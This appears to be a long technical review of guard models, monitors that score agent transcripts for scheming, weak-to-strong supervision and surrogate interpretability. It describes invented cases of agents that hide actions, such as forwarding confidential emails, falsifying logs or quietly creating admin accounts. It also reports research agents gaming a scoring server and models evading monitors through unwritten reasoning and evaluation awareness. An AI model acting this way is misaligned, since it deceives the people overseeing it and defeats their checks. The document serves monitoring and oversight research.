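O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that another advantage of a separate guard is its independence from the closed model. If a prompt has led the closed model to give a harmful answer, the same weights then judge that answer with the prompt still in context. A small guard may understand less of the conversation, but the prompt hasn't already influenced it. O'Shei adds that a company relying on Anthropic's self-assessment has no independent check of its own, and expects most companies to use both a frontier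 model's assessment and fixed controls that the model's reasoning can't override.

Outside operators that have to enforce their own rules have the strongest reason to use a small guard. The operator can choose the policy, measure the false alarms, keep using the version it tested and block an answer before the user sees it. Self-assessment runs inside Anthropic, against Anthropic's usage policy, and users can't see the results, but it is better suited to finding misuse that takes knowledge to recognise or that only shows up across many conversations.

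An operator can imitate self-assessment by sending a finished conversation back to the closed model and asking for a rating. The model may do this less well than one that Anthropic has trained for the task, but its ratings could help find the guard's misses, which is the hardest part of testing a guard. In the example of a million conversations, the guard missed 10. If the closed model's ratings were as accurate as Fable 5's and its mistakes were unrelated to the guard's, it would flag about 8 of those 10, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations. Among the conversations the guard passed, a reviewer would find roughly one miss in every 1,300 that the closed model flagged, compared with one in every 99,000 read at random. This method would still miss harm that neither model recognises.

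## Watching agents at work: small trained monitors

A guard reads messages, but an agent can cause harm in a step it never mentions to the user. Suppose someone asks an agent to schedule a meeting. The agent schedules it, but also forwards several confidential emails to an outside address, then reports only that the meeting is on the calendar. The report is true, and the harm appears only in the record of the agent's actions, which can run to thousands of words for a single task. A monitor reads these records and gives each one a suspicion score, so people only have to read the highest-scoring ones.

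Guard models trained on chat can be bad at monitoring agents, as Qwen3Guard was when tested on agents' records. In a study published in May 2026, researchers trained open models to judge other agents, using only the agents' actions. One of these open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, outperformed several commercial models but not the strongest.

### Actions without reasoning

An action-only monitor gets the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (such as the commands it runs and the emails it sends) and whatever the tools return. It doesn't get the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many agents write out before they act.

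Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, also built monitors that don't see the agent's written reasoning. They argue that this reasoning doesn't always match what drives a model's decision, that some kinds of training make it hard to read, and that future models may not reason in readable text at all. Outsiders often can't see the full reasoning anyway, because the developer of a closed model returns at most a summary.

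OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform action-only monitors in practical settings. A developer that can read its own model's full reasoning therefore has an advantage over a customer who can only watch the same agent from outside, whatever monitor the customer uses.

### Writing down what counts as scheming

Both studies look for scheming, which Storf and colleagues define broadly as an AI model actively deceiving people about its actions and intentions while pursuing goals they wouldn't want. Frontier models rarely do this unprompted, so there are few real examples to learn from. Both studies start from a written specification of scheming, which helps with this shortage because researchers can have a language model produce examples that fit it.

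The wording matters when, for example, an agent told to tidy up a server deletes a live database. If the agent reports what it did, it has made a serious mistake but hasn't schemed. The specification applies if it edits the log and reports that the database was already missing, because it has then deceived someone.

Even then, a monitor can observe only half of what the definition requires. It can find that the agent's report is false by comparing it with the agent's actions, but it has to infer the agent's goal from those actions, and most sequences of actions have more than one explanation.

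### Two readings of one record

The researchers behind the May 2026 study dealt with this by training their monitors to write a rationale that argues both sides. Here is an invented case, modelled on one of the tasks that Storf and colleagues used for testing. An agent has to add a storage folder to a company's cloud configuration. It adds the folder and also creates a new administrator account, and its final message mentions only the folder. The rationale would have three parts:

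1. **The strongest innocent reading.** The agent may have copied a standard template that includes an account for managing the folder, and left it out of the message to be brief.
2. **The strongest misaligned reading.** The agent created lasting access to the company's systems that nobody asked for, and kept quiet about it.
3. **The conclusion.** Managing one folder doesn't take administrator rights over everything, and a new administrator is not a detail that an honest summary would skip. The record is highly suspicious.

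A monitor that only looks for misbehavior will flag many ordinary records, because agents routinely delete files, change permissions and retry failed commands. Making it write the best innocent explanation first should reduce these false alarms, if the model is good enough to think of one.

The open models learned the format from a stronger model, the teacher. A separate model acted as judge, so the teacher didn't grade its own work. The main stage was supervised fine-tuning on up to 8,688 records. In this method, called distillation, a smaller model gains some of a larger one's skill by copying its output.

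The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which brought a smaller gain. This isn't surprising, because a rationale gives the student several hundred words to learn from for each record, while a reward is a single number. Most of the gain from training came from imitating another model, which affects how much to trust the rationale.

### Partial AUROC

Ordinary AUROC includes a monitor's performance at thresholds that produce too many false alarms for anyone to choose. Storf and colleagues therefore score their monitors by partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the ROC curve where the false-positive rate is below 20%.

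The nine answers that served earlier to illustrate AUROC show how much this can change a score. That detector had an AUROC of 0.85. To stay below a false-positive rate of 20%, it can't flag any of the five harmless answers, and then it catches just two of the four bad ones. The area under this part of the curve is

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

The maximum area is 0.20. Dividing the detector's area by this maximum gives the average share of bad cases it catches across this range of false-positive rates, which is 50% here. Guessing would give an area of 0.02, or 10% of the maximum.

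Some software rescales the result so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With A for the area and f for the highest false-positive rate allowed, the formula is

rescaled score = ½ × (1 + (A − f²/2) / (f − f²/2))

which turns 0.10 into 0.72. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which version each one uses, because 0.10, 0.50 and 0.72 can all describe the same detector.

A company whose agents complete 10,000 harmless tasks a day would get about 2,000 false alarms a day at a false-positive rate of 20%. In its *early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR gives an example where the monitor's threshold is set to flag 5% of innocent runs, which would be 500 a day for this company. A good partial AUROC up to a 20% false-positive rate doesn't guarantee a good detection rate at 5%, let alone at 0.1%, so an operator should check the ROC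 curve near the threshold it plans to use.

Whole-number scores can also prevent an operator from reaching a low false-positive rate. Storf and colleagues had their monitors rate each record from 1 to 10, and used a 5 if no valid rating came back. If a monitor gives only whole numbers and rates 3% of innocent records 10, any threshold that flags records rated 10 has a false-positive rate of at least 3%. With an open monitor, the operator can read the log-probabilities of the possible ratings and average the ratings, weighted by probability. A record with a 70% probability of a 9 and a 30% probability of a 10 then scores 9.3, and ranks below one that scores 9.8.

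### Against commercial monitors

On six unfamiliar datasets, the trained Qwen3.5-27B beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller commercial models, which had a prompt but no special training. It trailed the strongest commercial monitors, which cost more to run.

This result is more convincing because the test datasets were unlike the training records. Young's tests of guard classifiers showed how far a detector's accuracy can fall on prompts that its developers didn't choose. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and Google has since released Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. A monitor that beats Gemini 2.5 Pro may not come close to the models a customer could rent today.

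Prompted monitors seem to stop improving after a little work on the prompt, so a reasonable prompt should have been enough to compare the commercial models fairly. Storf and colleagues tried a minimal prompt, a prompt picked from a set of candidates, and one optimised by the automatic tool GEPA. The picked prompt did as well as the GEPA one, and further optimisation made the prompts fit the training examples too closely without helping on new ones.

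A "small" monitor with 27 billion weights still takes up 54 GB at the usual two bytes per weight, more than three times the memory that Mistral AI gives for running its guard, Shieldstral. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a family of much smaller open models, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. The laboratory trained them on only about 1,000 examples, which it selected by estimating how informative each one was. For an unsafe record, the models can also identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The paper reports results comparable to those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

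The 4-billion-weight version of AgentDoG had an accuracy of 92.2% on the R-Judge benchmark but only 72.4% on ATBench, even though ATBench uses the same classification of risks that guided AgentDoG's training data. Accuracy also doesn't show how many false alarms there were. On a test set that is half unsafe, as ATBench almost exactly is, a monitor with 90% accuracy could have a false-positive rate anywhere from 0 to 20%. AgentDoG's scores can't be compared with those of the action-only monitors, because it covers more than scheming, including agents that follow malicious instructions hidden in a file.

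A cheaper monitor can be worth using even if it is less accurate. Suppose a small monitor costs 1 cent per record and a strong one costs 10 cents. Running the strong monitor on 10,000 records a day costs $1,000. Running the small one on all of them and sending the 5% it rates most suspicious to the strong one costs $150. This can miss bad records that the strong monitor would have caught, because the strong monitor never reads what the small one lets through. If the small monitor puts 80% of the bad records in its top 5%, and the strong one recognises 90% of those, the pair catches 72%, whereas the strong monitor alone might catch 90%. An operator who can't afford $1,000 a day could instead spend the $150 on running the strong monitor on a random sample of 1,500 records, or 15% of the total, but that would catch only about 13.5% of the bad ones.

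### Better procedures for weak monitors

An operator could give a weak monitor a better procedure instead of training it. *No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) compares five procedures, including questioning the agent and holding a debate about what it did, across five monitor models and two types of task.

No procedure was best for every model. GPT-5 needed only to read the record directly. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31 with what the paper calls blind debate, in which the model giving the verdict reads only the debaters' arguments, not the record. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, GPT-4o scored at most 0.69 without the debate. GPT-4o mini, the weakest model mentioned in the abstract, gained less with every procedure.

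According to the paper's summary, these strategies help stronger models more than weak ones, but in its own examples the biggest gain went to a model in the middle. GPT-5 needed little help, and GPT-4o mini perhaps couldn't make good use of it. Either way, the result is discouraging for someone hoping to get by with a small monitor, because a clever procedure doesn't make up for a model that can't follow the record.

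More information didn't always help either. On tasks where agents cheated to get a high score, the agents' reasoning sometimes misled the judges. This is one reason to use monitors that see only actions, though OpenAI's finding that reading the chain of thought generally helps still holds.

The two-sided rationale resembles a debate that one model holds with itself, but the monitor in the May 2026 study learned this procedure through training. *No One Monitor Fits All* is about monitoring strategies and doesn't settle whether training would lift a weak model over the same threshold. Qwen3.5-27B's results are a reason to think it can. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that giving a weak monitor longer to reason helped in OpenAI's experiments, but this also makes the monitor slower and more expensive, which reduces the saving.

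### What the written rationale shows

A rationale helps the person reviewing a flagged record by pointing them to the relevant part, for example the administrator account on line 212. The source of the text doesn't matter much for this use, because the reviewer checks the claim against the record.

The monitor's written argument is much weaker as an explanation of its score. The monitor learned to write text like its teacher's, so it might produce a sensible-looking argument while its score depends on something else, such as the length of the record or the presence of the word "admin". It can also pick up the teacher's habits along with its skill, much as ExecTune's guide learned to mention a "gold solution" that it had never been given. The innocent reading deserves particular caution because the monitor always has to write one, so its presence doesn't show whether the monitor gave that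 possibility any real weight.

Because the weights are open, an operator can test the connection instead of guessing. In the case of the cloud configuration, there are several things to try:

- **Skip the rationale.** Make the monitor give its score straight after the record. If the scores for a few hundred records hardly change, the rationale isn't contributing much to them.
- **Replace the conclusion.** Write a conclusion that clears the agent, insert it after the two readings and let the monitor continue. If the score stays at 9 out of 10, the monitor isn't basing its score on the conclusion.
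- **Edit the record.** Take out the step that creates the administrator account. If the score falls to 2, that step mattered. If it only falls to 8, the monitor was reacting to something that its rationale didn't mention.

The last test is the most informative because it doesn't depend on the rationale. The second test can mislead when the score follows the inserted conclusion. That result shows that the score depends on the monitor's written text, but the original conclusion may still have depended on factors that the two readings leave out.

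None of this shows what the agent was trying to do. Even if the rationale passes every test, and the monitor gave a high score because it classified the new account as a backdoor, the agent might have created the account only because it copied a bad template.

### Learning from staged misbehaviour

A monitor needs labelled examples of scheming. Most of the labels in the May 2026 study came from agents that researchers had set up to misbehave.

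Storf and colleagues had language models write or act out 2,000 training records, half of them with scheming, and then filtered out the bad examples. A filter that works like the monitor would discard the cases of scheming it fails to recognise, which are the most useful ones for training the monitor. So they gave the filter the secret instructions behind each record. It then only had to confirm that the agent had carried them out, which is far easier than discovering them.

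They tested the monitor on 7,500 records of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro working in real software environments. In half of these, the agent had a harmful side task as well as its main one. The researchers removed the instruction for the side task before the monitor read the record, and they labeled the record using a program that checked whether the agent had completed the side task. Such labels are unusually reliable because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of what the agent meant.

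Prompts that Storf and colleagues had chosen using only the invented records still worked on the records from real environments. This is good evidence that the monitors' skill transfers from one kind of staging to another, but not that it extends to an agent that schemes for its own reasons. An agent told to do two jobs may go about the second in a recognisable way, for instance by finishing the official task and then turning abruptly to something unrelated. A monitor could do well in every staged test by learning to spot this pattern.

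The selection of cases could also make the monitors look better than they are. Storf and colleagues dropped the runs in which the agent had a side task but didn't complete it, about 49% of all runs with a side task. This avoids labeling an agent as misbehaving when it ignored the instruction, but it also removes failed attempts, which an operator would want to know about. The side tasks were also deliberately blatant, so the scores don't apply to milder misconduct such as gaming a test.

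Even small choices in how testers stage attacks can change a monitor's measured miss rate. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. An operator who reads that a monitor misses 1% of attacks should therefore ask how the testers generated the attacks.

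The operator can at least add its own examples by running its own agent and tools on a few hundred staged harmful tasks in a copy of its systems. Measuring the detection rate requires staged tasks, but ordinary traffic is enough to measure false alarms, as with guards.

### Agents that are harder to monitor

All of these scores come from testing monitors on particular agents, and the agents are changing. Monitorability depends on the agent as much as on the monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

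In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might change, and warned that its foundations were likely to erode unless somebody acted. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in models it tested before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

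*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this leaves less for a monitor to read. Models also notice when they are being tested. In 96% of runs before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, which makes it harder to know whether its behaviour in tests is typical.

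In simulated tests by AISI, a monitor that saw only actions also missed recent models' misbehaviour more often than that of earlier models, even though it did not rely on reading their reasoning. The tests used a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to take part in 64% of the runs, so the results show what such a model can do, not how often it would do it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

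Small monitors are probably more exposed to this than large ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as one frontier model watching another. The monitor can then improve along with the agent. A downloaded monitor stays as it is, so a detection rate measured on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could be badly out of date for an agent built on GPT-6 Astra. The operator would have to stage misbehaviour with the new model and rerun the test, which is possible only if the new model follows instructions to misbehave.

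## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

Qwen3.5-27B learned to monitor agents by imitating a stronger model. In weak-to-strong supervision, a developer instead trains a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. Researchers study this mainly because people may increasingly have to train AI models that know more than they do. In the experiments, a small model takes the place of the people.

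An advisor or a guard acts every time the combined system runs, but a teacher has done its work by the time training ends. Its mistakes may or may not have ended up in the strong model's weights, and studying the teacher alone can't settle which. (A weak monitor that reads a strong agent's record, by contrast, never changes the agent.)

### Teacher, student and ceiling

The standard experiment comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study at OpenAI that first appeared in 2023. It compares three models:

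- **The weak teacher** is a small model that the researchers train on half of a dataset, using the true labels. It then labels the other half.
- **The strong student** is a larger model that trains only on the teacher's labels.
- **The ceiling** is the same larger model trained on true labels instead.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

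If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels 75%, and the same student trained on true labels 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones.

A student with a high PGR can still be unreliable. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get a fifth of the questions wrong. PGR is also unstable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. If the teacher scored 78% and the ceiling were 80%, a one-point change in the student's score due to chance would move the PGR by 0.5. Calculating PGR also requires true labels, which a developer wouldn't have in the situation the experiment imitates.

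### GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the smallest trained with far less than a millionth of GPT-4's compute. On 22 language benchmarks, plain training on weak labels gave a PGR above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to 0 with the smallest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size. Results were worst on the task most like real alignment training, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, where the PGR was usually about 0.1.

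Plain training rewards the student for copying the teacher, mistakes included. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which also rewards the student for sticking to its own answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, teacher's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to the target. The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and the student gives it 20%. Plain training pulls the student towards 70%. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 17.5%, so the student continues to predict that the statement is false.

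With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly hurt smaller students, which makes sense, because the method only helps if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees. The rounding threshold assumes that half the examples are true, so it would need adjusting for a rare class such as harmful prompts.

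Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. One is that a future model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, and may learn to do that instead of giving its best answer. They tested an extreme version of this problem by adding the teacher's label to every prompt, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

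The other problem is that GPT-4 had probably read text resembling many of the benchmark questions, so the knowledge was easy to bring out. An experiment with image models that had never trained on labelled pictures avoided this problem and still gave PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42, so the copying problem is more worrying.

### When disagreement means improvement

A student can only beat its teacher by disagreeing with it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the amount of disagreement, which they call misfit, is a lower limit on the improvement:

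student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

All three quantities are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 1.0 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.3, the student's error is at most 0.7.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. It represents the functions the student could learn as a flat region, with the truth inside it and the teacher's labels at a point outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the teacher. The lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Rearranging this gives the formula.

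This takes several assumptions:

- The models predict numbers, such as a molecule's solubility, and training minimises squared error.
- The student's possible functions form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training changes only the last layer.
- The truth is in that set.
- The student finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels, with unlimited examples.

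A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms that can matter. In one test on molecules, Charikar and colleagues trained students with eight different teachers, and all eight students had a larger error than the simple formula allows (1.07 against 0.90 in the best case). The formula was still useful for choosing between the students, since the one with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest real error.

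The crucial assumption, the one about the truth, is that the strong model already has what it needs to represent the right answer. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one taught the weaker one, misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. Drawing a conclusion from two models' disagreement therefore requires knowing which one is better.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, but only for an unusual training method that blends several final layers. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other theories assume that the student has more capacity, trains under tighter constraints or stops early, before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. That paper finds that a student can gain without any of these advantages if it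 gets a moderate number of labels, and points to evidence from language models that too many labels eventually wipe out the gain. Burns and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their PGR on the language benchmarks would have been about 0.15 higher if they had been able to stop each run at its best moment rather than at the end.

### Nine Claude agents at work on the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion weights, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Both are open models from Alibaba. The main task was again to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

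Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, read each other's findings on a shared forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97.

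The comparison is somewhat biased toward the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, and they were tuning old methods, not looking for new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods by their test-set scores. Neither point comes close to explaining a difference of 0.74.

Giving each agent a different vague starting point, such as reweighting the data, helped a lot. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human result.

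### Correcting the teacher's labels, step by step

Wen and colleagues give pseudocode for five of the agents' methods. One of them, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78 by estimating when the teacher is likely to be wrong and correcting its labels before training.

1. The code asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, A or B, using several prompt wordings and both orders. Each time it records the difference between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B".
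2. It describes each example by the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
3. It fits a model of the teacher's errors. For each example this estimates how often the teacher would pick A if A were better, and how often if B were better. No true labels go into this step. The code looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
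4. It combines both models' opinions using Bayes' rule and adjusts how sharp the resulting probabilities are.
5. It trains the strong model on these corrected labels, puts the trained model's predictions in place of the original ones and repeats the correction. It does this twice.

Suppose the strong model initially gives A a 30% chance of being better, and the teacher picks A. If the teacher picks A on examples like this 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is, the odds that A is better become (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.1), or about 3.9, which is a 79% chance. If the teacher's rates are 60% and 50%, the odds are about 0.51, or a 34% chance, so the corrected label stays close to the strong model's initial estimate.

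The worse the teacher's labels are, the more the student trains on its own predictions. This is a sensible way to draw out the student's existing knowledge, but it complicates the analogy with human supervision. The method works when the strong model's initial predictions are honest and roughly right. If those predictions were systematically skewed, the method could treat correct labels as errors and reinforce the skew.

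### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, changing only settings such as the learning rate. The models had to judge whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code was correct. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

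The researchers had the agents develop their methods on chat data because the other two tasks were too easy to cheat on. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs against tests, or grouped them by which language model had written them and worked out which groups contained more errors. Agents also tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Some extracted true labels from the server by changing the prediction for one example and checking whether the score went up.

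The researchers had not predicted any of this. They disqualified the entries they caught, but new shortcuts appeared after they patched the old ones. Some shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source, which are the usual safeguard against them. The best method's results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence that it works than its 0.97 on chat.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data about which answers people found helpful. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it was EM Posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best. They think it failed because the base model's preferences between A and B were too weak to correct many labels,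 and that letting the model reason before choosing might have helped. The trial provides no evidence that the approach works at scale, and only weak evidence that it fails, because Anthropic tested just one method.

### Who can train the student

All five published methods change the strong model's weights, and most need something more.

| Method | PGR | What it needs from the strong model besides training |
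|---|---|---|
| Finds a "truth direction" inside the strong model and trusts labels that agree with it | 0.93 | Activations, and direct changes to the weights |
| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Log-probabilities |
| Keeps the half of the labels that best fit how the strong model groups similar examples | 0.75 | Activations |
| Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 | Nothing |
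| Softens the labels that the strong model finds hardest to learn | 0.62 | Predictions, and the training loss on each example |

An outsider using a fine-tuning service might be able to train the student on confident labels first, if the service allowed further training of an already tuned model. The confidence scores are available because they come from the teacher, which is open. This simple method reached nearly three times the human result, so much of the agents' progress didn't depend on looking inside the student. But even this option is disappearing for OpenAI's models. In practice, only the developer of a closed model can use the full range of methods on it.

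Anthropic tried something similar in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

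That result is far more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial's, but the gap between the models was narrower. The teacher scored 156 on a general index of capability and the student scored 158. Sonnet 5 also chose its data using the same audit that produced the 65% figure, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment because it requires an unreleased version of the model and the means to train it.

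### Critiques in place of labels

Weak supervision can also work through text alone. A model more or less has to solve a hard problem to label it correctly, but it may be able to point out a missing step without knowing the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. This resembles an advisor commenting on a closed model's draft, except that nobody trained the critic for the job.

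| Percentage correct | Strong model alone | With weak critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.7 | 75.0 |

The strong model was Phi-4 (14 billion weights) in the first two rows and Qwen3-8B in the third. Their critics had 3.8 billion and 1.7 billion weights, respectively. The AIME gain is only two more problems out of 60, though the critic itself solved just 40% of the 60.

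Jin and colleagues also report larger gains when the strong model gets up to 16 attempts and a question counts as solved if any of them is right. On GPQA Diamond, this "pass@16" score rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. A user would benefit from this only if they could recognise the right attempt.

Much of the IFEval gain may come from the act of revising, whatever the quality of the critique. Jin and colleagues picked out critiques that had led the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, and reused them on its other attempts at the same question. With 16 attempts, the model solved 88.0% of the tasks with these bad critiques, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 77.8% with none. They didn't test revision without a critique, so the critic's contribution is unclear. On GPQA Diamond, bad critiques lowered the score with four attempts to 68.2%, from 74.8% for the strong model alone.

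They then trained the strong model to behave as if it had received a helpful critique. This again requires access to the model's weights, as well as known answers, because a critique counted as helpful only if the revised answer was correct. Phi-4's IFEval score rose to 68.7%, less than the 72.1% it reached by reading critiques. On other GPQA questions, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% halfway through training but fell to 39.3% by the end. An outsider working with a closed model therefore loses little by using the text-only version, although it requires an extra critique and revision for each question.

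### From the teacher's errors to the student's

Anyone can inspect and test the open teacher, but its accuracy and its rate of agreement with the student don't determine how accurate the student is. Suppose the teacher labels 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the trained student agrees with it on 75% of them. The student's accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. It is 95% if the student disagrees only where the teacher is wrong, and 45% if it disagrees only where the teacher is right.

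In practice, students copy some of their teachers' errors but not all. Burns and colleagues found that students trained without the confidence loss agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors. Adding the confidence loss further reduced agreement with the teacher, mainly on questions the teacher had got wrong.

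The kind of error in the weak model's labels matters as much as the number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of false labels with the same overall accuracy, and the resulting PGRs varied widely. The student quickly picked up the pattern when the errors fell on the longest prompts, but random errors gave it no pattern to learn, and its accuracy often kept improving throughout training. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. A strong student can filter out a teacher's noise, but what the teacher cannot represent limits what the student can learn from it. A developer who finds a systematic mistake in the teacher therefore has good reason to check the student for it, while scattered mistakes are less of a concern.

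The teacher's activations can also help identify which of its labels are correct. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to predict this from the activations, then trained students only on the labels rated most likely to be correct. The network was trained on questions with known answers from one benchmark and also worked on other benchmarks in the same format. With a 1-billion-weight teacher, a 13-billion-weight student scored 74.7% on general knowledge when trained on unfiltered labels, 80.9% on filtered labels and 81.2% on true labels. The method doesn't need access to the student's activations, so it would work through a fine-tuning service.

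The filter was less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Removing wrong labels also didn't always make the student as good as one trained on true labels. In a chess experiment with the same two models, the student solved 41.5% of puzzles after training on trusted labels and 54.5% after training on true ones. One possible reason is that filtering also changes which examples remain. With a different teacher, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filter favoured easy puzzles. This selection helped a 14-billion-weight student, which solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on trusted labels, compared with 39.9% after training on true labels for randomly chosen puzzles. Replacing the few trusted labels that the dataset counted as wrong lowered the score slightly, to 43.6%.

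To find out which errors the student inherited, a developer has to test it. With a few hundred questions whose answers are known, they can measure how often the student follows the teacher when the teacher is right and how often when it is wrong. If those rates are 90% and 40%, and the teacher is 70% accurate, the student will be right on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% of similar questions. Neither rate can be measured on questions too hard for anyone to check, which are the ones where people most want weak-to-strong supervision to work.

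## Explaining a closed model through an open one

People study an open model as a surrogate because they can't study the closed one, and they hope their findings hold for both. The surrogate takes no part in producing the system's answers. People usually want to find out which words or sentences in the prompt led the closed model to give a particular answer.

Two studies measured how well one model's explanations fit another model, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that cheap models can explain expensive ones with over 90% fidelity. Chlenski and colleagues found that models that give the same answer often differ in what led them to it.

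### How LIME explains an answer

LIME explains a model's answer by changing the input many times and recording the model's output each time. It works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. For example, if a model labels the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive, LIME runs the model on many altered versions of the sentence and records how it labels each one.

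1. LIME makes about 1,000 copies of the sentence, each with some words deleted at random.
2. The model labels every copy.
3. LIME gives each word a weight, choosing the weights so that adding up those of the remaining words predicts the model's output as well as possible.

The weights are the explanation, so a large positive weight for "superb" and a small negative one for "thin" would mean that "superb" contributed most to the positive label. Liu and colleagues also tested Kernel SHAP, a related method that differs mainly in how much each copy counts.

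Explaining 50 answers this way takes 50,000 calls to the model, which would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the altered copies through a small open model and used the resulting weights to explain the expensive model's answers.

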